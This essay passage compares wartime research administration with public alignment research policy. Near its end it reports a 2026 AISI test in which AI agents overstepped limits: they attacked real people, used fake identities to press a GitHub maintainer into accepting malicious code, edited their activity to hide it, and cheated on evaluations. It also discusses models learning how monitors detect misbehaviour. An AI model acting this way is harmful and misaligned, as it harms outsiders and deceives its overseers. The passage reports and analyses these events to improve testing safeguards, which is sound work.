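Scientists had no general exemption from the draft. Local boards decided each case, and an employer had to show that the man was doing war work that nobody else could do. A Scientific Personnel office at OSRD handled deferments for the agency's staff and its contractors' staff. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Draft and the Bomb (1942)*, describes how secrecy made this awkward. Some boards suspected that the men were avoiding service, and OSRD had to persuade them without revealing the project. One request to an official in Missouri described the man as a "cyclotron engineer" at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical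 Laboratory. Wellerstein points out that anyone who collected all the requests could have worked out which specialists the bomb project needed and where they worked.

In September 1942 Norman Hilberry, an associate director of the Chicago laboratory, suggested another argument for deferment. Even junior assistants understood roughly what the laboratory was doing, so the enemy might learn about it if one was drafted and captured. He had looked for women with physics degrees to fill these jobs and found few he considered qualified. He also doubted that women should supervise the crews of high school boys, so his prejudice probably made the shortage worse. The following month General Groves effectively authorised automatic deferments for everyone on the bomb project.

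Deferments became less secure later in the war. In 1944, according to Time, Roosevelt ordered a review of five million occupational deferments because the draft was 200,000 men short of its quota. Deferments probably helped laboratories keep staff as well as recruit them, since a young physicist who quit war work risked being drafted.

Laboratories also competed for the same people. OSRD ranked its projects partly to decide which should get scarce scientists, and favoured radar, fission and penicillin. John Burchard, who headed one of its divisions, recalled that universities slow to take contracts lost scientists to those that had started earlier. By 1944, he wrote, contractors could take on a new problem only by dropping an old one.

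Meanwhile, the armed forces were using many of their own scientists poorly. Delo (1948), in *Scientists in Uniform, World War II*, surveyed members of scientific and engineering societies for the Army and heard from 15,157 who had served. About 37% had done work that made little or no use of their technical skills, including 48% of those drafted and 23% of those commissioned directly. Only about half of the people surveyed replied, and dissatisfied scientists may have been more likely to do so, but that would not easily explain the gap between the two groups. More likely, officers who commissioned scientists directly often had a technical job in mind for them, whereas the draft was simply meant to supply soldiers.

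### What it cost universities

Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, estimated that the war had deprived the country of about 150,000 bachelor's degrees in science and technology. He expected the shortfall in advanced degrees to reach about 17,000 by 1955. Ray Lyman Wilbur, Stanford's chancellor, said in 1944 that the number of science students was less than a third of normal, according to The Ration Card's *Deferment Urged for Students* (2019), a summary of his press conference. Both men were advocates, Wilbur for student deferments and Bush for federal scholarships, but the true losses were probably not small. The historian Rebecca Stone writes that the war "decimated the field" of science even as it raised its status.

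The draft caused most of the loss of students, and OSRD did further damage by taking their teachers. But OSRD also provided some training. Gross and Sampat think that the intensity of wartime work produced a generation of researchers and research managers who served the country well in the Cold War. This experience helped people who were already advanced enough to join a war laboratory, while younger people who had not yet finished a degree lost out.

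The same could happen on a smaller scale in alignment, which is already short of mentors. If a public programme hires a good supervisor from a university to do research full-time, it gets more research this year but fewer researchers in five years, because she is no longer training students. The programme could instead pay for three days of her week and leave two for students.

### How much computing public programmes provide

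If the Alignment Project divided its full £5 million of cloud credits equally among its 60 projects, each would get about £83,000. National facilities provide much more computing but share it among many fields. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. Its nearest American counterpart, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers access to computing from federal agencies and companies.

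For scale, Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. The table assumes a comparable chip rents for $3 an hour.

| Resource | Chip-hours | Share of Llama 3.1 405B's training |
|---|---|---|
| One project's equal share of the credits | 37,000 | 0.1% |
| All the Alignment Project's credits | 2.2 million | 7% |
| Isambard-AI for a year, with no other users or downtime | 47.7 million | 155% |

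Most alignment experiments don't involve training a large model from scratch. With 37,000 chip-hours, a team could run an eight-chip server for six months and use it to prompt a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B or study the model's internals. But the team could not train two large models on different data to see which became more deceptive. Even all the project's credits would cover only a fraction of the computing needed to train one such model. Llama 3.1 is more than two years old, and developers have very probably used far more computing on their strongest models since.

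Researchers can use smaller models in place of large ones, much as the Manhattan District used silver in place of copper. But silver conducts electricity at least as well as copper, and nobody can be sure that a small model will misbehave in the same ways as a large one. Scarce computing power could sensibly be used to repeat a few of the most important small-model experiments at a much larger scale and find out how often the results hold.

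### What a peacetime government could use instead

The United States still has preference ratings. Under Commerce Department rules, an order for an approved national defence programme can carry one of two ratings, DX or DO, and takes precedence over unrated orders. In principle, a defence agency that needed chips to test dangerous models might be able to use one. But the agency would still have to pay for the chips, and most alignment research would be hard to present as a defence order. If agencies building military AI also used ratings, the testers could end up behind a long line of other urgent customers, as the Manhattan District did at General Electric.

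Reserving computing power would probably work better. A government could lease a block of chips and give projects quarterly allotments, as the Controlled Materials Plan did with steel. At $3 an hour, 1,000 chips would cost about $26 million a year, nearly three-quarters of the Alignment Project's fund. The programme should expect forecasts to be wrong and let teams return hours they don't need without having their next allotment cut. Otherwise teams will run pointless experiments at the end of every quarter to use up their hours.

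Small teams shouldn't have to apply for every hour of computing time. Physics Today's *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* (1951) reported that, during the Korean War, laboratories could certify their own need for limited amounts of metal each quarter, including up to five tons of carbon steel. If 60 alignment teams could each claim 5,000 chip-hours a quarter, they would use at most 14% of the 1,000-chip block. The programme could keep another 5% for urgent work, such as testing a model just before its release. To prevent priorities from inflating again, it should fix that share in advance and require anyone requesting urgent time to name the experiment that would be delayed.

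A government can borrow alignment researchers, though it can't draft them or offer them draft exemptions. Many of OSRD's senior people kept their university posts, and the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act now lets federal agencies take staff on loan from universities and some non-profits, usually for up to two years at a time. The Act doesn't cover employees of ordinary companies, so borrowing people from AI developers would need another arrangement, with strict limits on which models they could evaluate. Secondments don't increase the number of researchers, so an agency that borrows an academic should pay for a replacement to teach her students.

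Exemptions from public pay scales can help recruit people who would otherwise join a developer. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered up to £145,000, about half of it an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. Developers can still offer several times as much, so the exemption will mostly attract people who already want to work for the public but can't afford a very large pay cut. The exemption could also become less effective, as an AA-1 rating did, if AISI, ARIA and several universities all get extra money to hire the same fifty people.

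Training takes longer, but it adds people. *Allocating Labor Supply*, from the same history of wartime administration, recounts that many people predicted a general labour shortage from early 1942, yet no procedures were in place when it arrived in autumn 1943. Officials had put off measures that would have helped because they couldn't yet see a shortage. In alignment research, the shortage of supervisors is already visible, and a doctoral student who starts in 2027 is unlikely to be supervising others before the early 2030s.

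## Sharing results with allies while keeping some secret

A country short of researchers can also use results its allies already have. NDRC got one of its most important results from Britain in autumn 1940, before the two governments had agreed on what Britain would get in return.

### What the Tizard mission brought

Sir Henry Tizard, a chemist who had overseen Britain's early work on radar, suggested in early 1940 that Britain share its radar secrets with the United States, whose factories could produce far more equipment. Bournemouth University's *The Tizzard Mission* recounts that neither Winston Churchill nor the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt agreed. Tizard still arranged for a colleague, A. V. Hill, to go to Washington and explore the idea.

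Hill met Bush in May, ready to describe Britain's war research and propose an exchange. According to the National Academy of Sciences' history, the British government hesitated to give information to a neutral country and had not authorised him to disclose anything, so he went home to press for permission. After France fell in June and Britain expected to be next, the government relented.

By 12 September Tizard was in Washington with a team of seven. War History Online's *75th Anniversary of the Tizard Mission*, a popular account, lists some of what they had packed in a plain metal box. The box held a fuze, plans for Frank Whittle's jet engine, and the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, the first technical description of an atomic bomb. It also held a cavity magnetron, a valve that generates powerful radio waves a few centimetres long.

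*The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age* (Brittain, 1985) credits the cavity magnetron to two British physicists, Henry Boot and John Randall. It was a copper block with a ring of hollows around a central electrode. Electrons circling in a magnetic field passed the openings of the hollows and made them resonate, a little like air blown across the top of a bottle.

Shorter waves let a small aerial produce a narrow radar beam, because the beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. A dish 75 centimetres across, which can fit in an aircraft's nose, produces a beam about 8 degrees wide at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. At 1.5 metres, the wavelength of earlier British airborne sets, the same beam would need an aerial more than 11 metres wide. IEEE AESS's *History Column* explains that microwaves gave crews a map-like picture of the ground,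 so they could navigate and bomb through cloud.

NDRC already had a section working on microwaves, but it lacked a strong enough transmitter. Less than two months after Tizard's team reached Washington, the Radiation Laboratory opened at MIT to build radar around the magnetron. MIT News' *How Tizard Mission paved way for MIT research* credits the mission with helping make MIT a major federally funded research university.

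### Why Britain gave first

Evanson's *The Tizard Mission* describes the British team as hoping to exchange its innovations for help with the war, although it was still unclear whether the United States would fight. But the team shared the magnetron without waiting for the Americans to agree to give something in return.

Bargaining over a secret is difficult because, as Kenneth Arrow later pointed out, a buyer can't judge what information is worth before hearing it and has no need to pay after hearing it. Tizard could largely ignore this problem because Britain wanted the Americans to use the magnetron more than it wanted payment. American radar would help defend Britain, and no factory could plan to make a valve its engineers had never seen. Waiting was also risky, because the secret would have been worth little to Britain after a German invasion.

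The same reasoning applies to many alignment results. If AISI finds a better way to detect deception in a model, Britain benefits when CAISI and the developers use it, even if they offer nothing in return. The reasoning doesn't apply to results that are valuable mainly because others lack them, such as a way to remove a model's safeguards.

### Offices in London and Washington

The mission could hand over only what Britain had in September 1940. To keep sharing results, Conant went to London early in 1941 to set up an NDRC office, and the British opened one in Washington. Gross and Sampat describe the London staff as the conduit between American and British researchers. The office eventually became a liaison division of OSRD, which managed the exchange of information and visits by scientists.

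Some scientists also worked inside the other country's laboratories. Edward Bowen, one of Tizard's team, stayed on to help MIT start its radar work, and MIT's Radiation Laboratory later ran a British branch beside the main British radar laboratory at Malvern. These scientists could probably pass on knowledge that written reports left out, such as which designs had been tried and failed.

Competing priorities and security restrictions sometimes hindered exchange with Britain. The US armed services also kept replacing the officers who dealt with OSRD's divisions, and each new officer had to learn the work from the beginning. OSRD partly made up for this through contacts with the services at several levels. AISI and CAISI could cheaply copy the better features of these wartime arrangements by placing two or three researchers in each other's offices for at least a year and overlapping their terms,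 so that a newcomer could work with someone who already knew the projects.

### The report in Briggs's safe

British findings on the atomic bomb had a much worse reception than the magnetron, partly because secrecy had left very few people who could pass them on.

In spring 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to vet papers on uranium and other defence subjects before journals published them. The scheme was voluntary and formally began in June. Within about a year, 237 journals had joined, and American publication on nuclear physics almost stopped. According to the National Academy of Sciences' history, American nuclear scientists could from then on exchange information only through Lyman Briggs's uranium committee. Briggs therefore had a duty to circulate results, which journal editors had not had before.

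Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American Uranium Committee, put the British reports in his safe. Even his own committee had not seen them, according to the historian Richard Rhodes, whom *Industrializing a small field* quotes. When Mark Oliphant came over in August 1941 to find out why the Americans had gone quiet, he told the committee's members what the reports contained. He then went to see the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, who took up the case with Conant and others.

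NDRC's London office obtained a draft of the British report that summer and sent it to Bush. When Bush went to Roosevelt in October, he therefore had the British conclusions through official liaison as well as the pressure Oliphant had stirred up. Oliphant usually gets the credit, and he deserves much of it, but having two channels may have mattered more than his determination.

If War History Online's list is right, the Frisch–Peierls memorandum had crossed the Atlantic a year earlier, in the same box as the magnetron. The Americans could test the magnetron by switching it on and measuring its power, but they could check the memorandum only by repeating calculations based on quantities that nobody had measured well. The magnetron also reached people with money and an immediate use for it. Alignment results will often resemble the memorandum, so a funder that sends an ally a worrying finding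 should include code that reproduces it and name someone who will answer questions.

### How the atomic exchange broke down

In October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work on the bomb, or even conduct it jointly. British scientists were then ahead, and ministers in London answered coolly. By the summer of 1942 the American programme had overtaken the British one, and the British asked for a partnership.

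American enthusiasm had faded by then. In January 1943 Conant set out rules that limited the British to information they could use in the current war. Britain couldn't build full-sized plants during the war, so the rules excluded most of what it wanted to know. Bush and Conant suspected that the British were mainly interested in nuclear power after the war, partly because the head of the British project came from the chemical company ICI. The British suspected the Americans of wanting a monopoly. Both suspicions had some basis, and the exchange of information almost stopped for several months.

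Churchill complained repeatedly to Roosevelt, and on 19 August 1943 they signed an agreement at Quebec. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or pass information to third parties without agreement. A joint committee in Washington would oversee the exchange. Scientists working on the same part of the problem could share results fully, but the two countries would exchange information about large plants case by case. Britain also gave up any claim to industrial or commercial advantages beyond what the president thought fair.

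British scientists then joined the American project, including the laboratory at Los Alamos. *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's part in the bomb, quotes one assessment that the British technical and engineering contribution was "practically nil", a view that few of the British at Los Alamos would have shared. Such disagreements make it hard to run an exchange as a trade, because each side remembers its own contribution as the larger one. The British group also included Klaus Fuchs, who passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Every extra laboratory with access added to the risk of leaks, though it doesn't follow that the Americans should have kept everyone out.

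Britain gave the United States the magnetron, but three years later this had not secured it a share in the atomic programme. A smaller ally would do well to get terms in writing while the larger one still needs something from it. AISI now has experienced evaluators that other governments want to work with, so this is a good time for Britain to agree with the United States on which findings each will share and how quickly. In September the White House tried to review American models before AISI tested them, which shows how quickly informal access can become uncertain.

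### What secrecy cost at home

Even within OSRD, NDRC's divisions shared with each other only what the work required, although divisions with related problems could have members in common. The medical side was more open. Gross and Sampat report that it held meetings for investigators and circulated non-confidential progress reports.

A need-to-know rule reduces the damage that one spy or careless employee can do. But the person who decides what information a researcher needs may not understand what she would do with it. At OSRD, for example, the radar division and the division for aiming guns were both responsible for radar-directed gunfire. OSRD settled at least one of the boundary disputes between its divisions by setting up a joint venture.

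Poor exchange of results also hindered the synthetic penicillin programme, because each failed reaction helped British and American chemists rule out possible structures for the molecule. Alignment research would suffer similarly. If a monitoring team hasn't heard that a training method makes models hide their reasoning, it may put too much trust in the reasoning those models show.

Patents provide the best evidence on what happens when a government hides inventions. During the war the US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, which halted patent applications and barred inventors from disclosing their inventions. Many covered radar, electronics, cryptography and synthetic materials. Daniel Gross studied the orders' effects in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) by tracking firms' patenting in the technical fields they covered. The government cancelled nearly all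 the orders together at the end of the war, which helps the study because officials did not release the most promising inventions first.

Gross estimated that firms moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also restricted the commercial use of the hidden inventions and reduced later work that built on them. It did appear to keep sensitive technology out of public view, which was the programme's main purpose. The harm to innovation and commerce is hard to measure exactly because officials chose to hide militarily useful inventions, and demand for some of those would have fallen after the war anyway.

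Alignment funders should worry most about researchers changing fields. An academic who can't publish has little to show an appointment committee, so if a funder often restricts results on one topic, good researchers may choose another. The funder could reduce this risk by registering the date of each restricted result, so that its author keeps the credit, and by writing confidential references that describe the work.

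### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Governments now have a case of this kind in cryptography. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government (Anthropic, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that their private conversations with the government had been going on since the summer. The companies dealt with CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes. Google also reported progress, though to a lesser extent.

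The public learned of it in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer | Developers begin telling the US government about their progress |
| October and November | Anthropic, then Google, reportedly pause their cryptography research |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind some newer encryption |
| 2 December | NSA and two other US agencies announce the private discoveries and urge a faster move to new standards |
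| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirms that the discovery is new and valid |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic describe their part in it |

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain heard from its American partner through classified channels. The exchange therefore seems to have gone through cyber and intelligence agencies that have worked together for decades. An alignment finding may not have such an established channel, particularly if it concerns how a model behaves rather than a weakness in encryption.

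Nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms. The companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US government told the operators of its most sensitive networks to find and remove several older methods.

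The official warning gave defenders something useful to do without publishing an attack, but it also caused confusion. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts tried to reassure businesses that AI had not cracked modern encryption. Many people confused the secret discovery with Anthropic's lattice research, published two days before the warning. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

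Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, blames some of this on who spoke publicly. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted only one short statement, with no technical details. As Soghoian understands it, cryptographers who knew more were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to the most important news in their field if they spoke. This left NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful source of technical information.

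Governments also need outside experts to check a secret result before acting on it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A subtle improvement in speed is much harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem it proves is the one that matters.

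Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither attack affected systems in production. Being less open in December seems sensible, because people were relying on the algorithms involved that time.

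### Whether to slow the research

NSA went beyond secrecy and asked the companies to stop. VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them had complied, but two anonymous sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused. The agency is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do, and give NSA the first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

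The risk of theft is a good reason to slow down. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress, and the companies are responsible for their own security. According to VandeHei, the companies believe they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power, so they may lack money rather than insight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to make decisions about this research.

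*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. Goldwasser argues that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attack, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer with unusual knowledge of the field, but she also has an interest in its freedom because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her argument in their statement, which did not mention a pause.

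The best evidence for her view is that two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third probably can too. But both companies have exceptionally strong models, and a rival with weaker ones might take much longer.

Keeping a discovery secret and pausing further research have different effects. Suppose replacing the weak cryptography will take 36 months, and a hostile state would need 12 months to find the weakness unaided. If the companies publish their method today, systems are exposed for 36 months. If they successfully withhold it, systems are exposed for 24. Pausing further research changes neither figure. A pause helps if the next discovery would be stolen before anyone could use it for defence, but does harm if it would have revealed another weak algorithm in time to replace it.

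On these assumptions, withholding the method is clearly worthwhile, but whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how well the companies guard their work. A short pause to improve security, with a set restart date, seems easier to justify than an open-ended one. The case for giving the NSA the first look is weaker, because a code-breaking agency may want to keep some weaknesses secret for its own use. If the NSA does get the first look, an agency whose only job is defence should get the finding on the same day.

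### Joint tests by AI institutes

Most alignment results are less dangerous than a way to break encryption, and governments can already share some of them through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name in December 2025.

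The members' first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1 405B's general knowledge, its tendency to make up facts, and its performance in several languages. A second, in early 2025, compared how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages. A third, that summer, covered AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information and how to test their hacking ability. The aim was mainly to improve the tests, not to rank the models. Institutes can get different scores for the same model if one gives it more attempts or words the instructions differently, so they need to agree on methods before they can rely on each other's results.

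OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in summer 2025, when they tested each other's publicly available models for misalignment and other problems and published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Using publicly available models made this easier because neither company had to reveal an unreleased product.

The network is well suited to this kind of work but would be a poor place to share dangerous secrets, because its members differ in their security, their intelligence alliances and their relations with the developers. Sensitive findings would be safer under the wartime arrangement, in which two countries worked closely together and placed some staff in each other's laboratories. Network members outside the smaller group should still get the conclusions and any protective measures, or they will have little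 reason to stay.

### A default rule for each kind of result

Different alignment results carry different risks if published. A proof about scalable oversight, or a report that a method failed, is usually safe to publish. A cheap way to remove safeguards could help attackers. An explanation of why a model became deceptive might reveal how its developer trains models, even if it would be useless to a criminal.

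In alignment research, the attacker can also be an AI model. Developers train new models on large amounts of published text, so a future model could learn from a paper exactly how a monitor detects misbehavior. Researchers can still publish the general method and how well it works, but they may need to keep the exact test questions private.

The rules below are an inference from the wartime cases and the events of December 2026. The periods are suggestions.

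| Kind of result | Who receives it first | What becomes public | Limit on secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to publish | Everyone | The full result, with code and failed attempts | None, after a two-week check for hidden dangers |
| Could help attackers | Affected developers and defensive agencies in at least two allied countries | That the problem exists, how serious it is and what to do about it | 90 days for the method, renewable only with written reasons |
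| Reveals a developer's secrets | The developer and the public body that paid for the work | The conclusion and enough of the method to judge it | Details stay confidential under the contract, but the conclusion does not |

A panel that includes an outside researcher in the field and someone from an allied institute should decide doubtful cases and renewals. The developer concerned should give evidence but not vote. If parts of a result belong to different classes, the researchers should separate them where they can. For example, they could publish the finding that a common monitoring method fails on one task in five, and restrict the prompts that make it fail.

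These rules would have worked well for the magnetron. It could obviously have helped the enemy, so Britain would have shared it with an ally that could use it and kept it from everyone else. The renewals would have ended in early 1943, when a British bomber carrying a magnetron crashed near Rotterdam and the Germans recovered it. By then, the Allies had gained more than two years' advantage.

These rules would also have helped with penicillin, where chemists needed to hear about each other's failures, and with wartime patents, because each secrecy order would have needed a new reason every 90 days. They would not have prevented the quarrel over the atomic bomb, because both governments had strong commercial and strategic interests in it, and rules about classes of result cannot replace an agreement between the countries.

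In the cryptography case, the rules would have kept the methods about as secret but made the announcement more orderly. The companies began reporting in the summer, so a panel would have reviewed the secrecy by late autumn. It might have allowed NIST to say which systems to replace first, and cleared a few independent cryptographers to confirm the findings in public. If naming an algorithm would have pointed attackers to the weakness, the panel could have listed several for replacement without revealing which was weak, much as NSA's guidance did.

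The British report on the bomb shows a fault in the rules. Sending it to two offices would have helped, particularly if each had to reply within ten days and the authors could then appeal to more senior officials. But following the second rule would also have meant announcing that an atomic bomb was feasible. Germany would have learned that the work was worth a large effort, and the public could have done nothing useful with the warning. The panel therefore needs the power to keep even the existence of a result secret, but only when disclosing it would help attackers and nobody could use the information to protect themselves.

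## Testing results and getting them used

A research result can reach the right people and still change nothing. OSRD's staff learned this from their own inventions, and by 1945 a good part of the agency was helping people manufacture, install and operate them.

### From laboratory model to battle

Baxter divides the life of a wartime device into stages. Researchers showed that it could work, engineers turned it into something a factory could make, and a manufacturer built enough for a field test. If the test went well, engineers adapted the design for mass production. The armed services then had to install and maintain the device, work out tactics and train people to use it.

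Each NDRC division had military liaison officers who followed a project through most of these stages. They exchanged information with the researchers, helped arrange field tests and eased the move into manufacturing. The services often changed officers, which also slowed adoption, because a newcomer might not know which tests a device had passed or who in his own service wanted it.

An Engineering and Transition Office helped move devices from the laboratory to the factory. When a device was ready for a field test, the office looked for a company that could make enough copies, whether one radar set or thousands of rockets. It had to make sure that the copies performed as well as the laboratory's model and that the company could get materials and increase production if the test succeeded.

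Bush created the Office of Field Service on 15 October 1943 to send scientists to the war theatres. By then, more than three years after NDRC's first meeting, he thought the Army and Navy probably needed scientists more to help them use existing weapons than to research new ones. The office was still expanding when the war ended. In August 1945 it had about 60 scientists working for the Pacific command and another 200 lined up to join them.

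### How radar got into service

The Radiation Laboratory at first expected to build a rough working model of a radar and have a manufacturer copy it in quantity. Gross and Sampat, drawing on Guerlac's history of wartime radar, explain why this failed. Very few companies had the facilities or experience to make radar, and those few were busy with other war orders. Hundreds of subcontractors made the parts. All these firms had to train engineers in an unfamiliar technology and needed detailed specifications, test equipment and special tools. Some also had to develop new ways of packing the sets for shipping.

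The laboratory and the companies solved this by exchanging people as well as drawings. A company typically sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about the device and prepare the drawings themselves. The company set up a production line only after building and testing prototypes. Researchers, company engineers and officers met often to settle the design, schedule and subcontractors. In the laboratory's last few years, company engineers often worked on a project from start to finish, and researchers followed it into the factory.

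The Army and Navy also posted officers to the larger laboratories, where they followed a device through development and production and could then go into the field as experts on it. This helped stop the laboratories from losing their own staff to the services. The Radiation Laboratory had lost about 100 people this way in the first two years, because the services wanted specialists, preferably in uniform, to set up experimental equipment.

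The laboratory's British branch was mainly a pool of specialists, equipment and workshop space, with a teletype link to MIT. Its staff fixed faults, modified radar sets and sometimes operated them under fire. They also told the designers how the sets performed in combat. Without such reports, Baxter writes, a laboratory could easily propose solutions that ignored what people can manage in battle. German industry had much less contact with the field. A representative of one large electrical firm complained that only one of its engineers had been allowed to see the firm's best radar sets in operation.

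### Why users misjudged new devices

Military testers without expert help often designed their own tests, misused a device or drew the wrong conclusions. A crew that had never used radar could mistake a badly installed aerial for a bad design. OSRD eventually found that it had to send scientists with its equipment.

Admiral Julius Furer, who coordinated the Navy's wartime research, writes in *Research and Development* (Furer, 1959) that faulty evaluation of early rockets almost led people to overlook their potential. He thought that operating forces were like any other consumers, and that scientists and engineers needed a good deal of salesmanship to win them over. He also said that before the war very few people in the services had any idea what weapons science might offer. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* considers this only a slight exaggeration.

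Rivalry made the Navy harder to persuade. The Naval Research Laboratory was hostile, so Bush had to find supporters in other Navy offices, which presumably delayed some projects. He could also appeal to the high command, as chairman of a committee that advised the Joint Chiefs of Staff on new weapons. The services did not allow anyone to promote unfinished weapons to commanders in the field, so scientists who tried to create demand that way could get into trouble.

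Too much enthusiasm could also ruin a device's chances of being adopted. Azon, a radio-guided bomb, had an early success against a viaduct at the Brenner Pass. After a success like that, Baxter explains, a command might treat a weapon as a miracle, use it for jobs it couldn't do and end up rejecting it. The scientist in the field therefore had to make sure the first trial was fair, and then discourage people from expecting too much.

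Bush set four conditions for these postings. The officer in charge had to want the scientist, share the necessary information and allow reasonable freedom in how the scientist worked. In return, the scientist reported to that officer, who decided where the reports went. The last condition probably made commanders more willing to accept an outsider, but it also let them withhold an unfavourable report. A publicly funded researcher inside an AI company would face the same problem, so the funder should keep the right to receive the findings directly.

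### Trials on prisoners and people in institutions

CMR also had to find out whether its treatments worked outside the laboratory. Army and Navy doctors arranged trials on soldiers. Many CMR contracts paid for tests of products such as malaria drugs and an influenza vaccine. Some of these tests used prisoners or people in institutions as subjects.

The inmates in the malaria programme had volunteered, but a prisoner may volunteer because he hopes for an earlier release or fears what will happen if he refuses. Some people in institutions may not have understood what the doctors were asking. Urgency was a good reason to run the trials quickly but a much weaker one for choosing people who had little freedom to refuse. Convenience probably influenced the choice too, since inmates stay in one place and doctors can watch them closely. Consent from volunteers who were free to leave would have meant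 more, though recruiting them would have taken longer.

### AISI's test of July 2026

In July 2026 an AISI test affected people who had not agreed to it and did not know about it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an experiment with two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent tries to solve a hacking challenge. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it disabled the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

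In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on the code-sharing platform GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

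A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed them only on 28 July, when data started leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. They had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran.

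A mistake in some of the prompts led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the test. That only partly explains the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider soon enough. It had some warning, having reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

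Other testers have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January. Its discovery is a good argument for outside review, because staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

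### What testers owe to people outside the test

CMR's trials could have done participants serious physical harm, while the software maintainers mainly risked lost time and damage to their project. But many of the prisoners at least knew they were in a trial. The maintainers had no chance to refuse, and if one of them had approved the code, it could have spread to everyone who used the software.

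There is a reasonable case for realistic tests, because if a test understates what a model can do, the developer may release the model with weak safeguards, and far more people could suffer. But AISI did not need real targets to observe this behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulation, and Mythos 5 frequently attacked there too. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

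Testers therefore can't rely on a model to recognise outsiders and leave them alone. In a follow-up in October, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Testers could give agents local copies of the tools and websites they need, and have someone outside the team approve any connection to the real internet. Urgency might justify getting that approval in a day instead of a month, but not skipping it. A person or an automatic monitor should also be able to stop a run immediately.

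If something still goes wrong, the tester should tell the people affected, repair the damage and pay them for the time they lost. AISI did much of this. It notified GitHub and others, helped remove what the agents had left behind, and published its account a week after the alert. It also planned an independent review by METR, and has stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. Public testers should arrange compensation before they begin. The government had not done this for the scientists who died in OSRD's airship test.

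### When nobody can give the order

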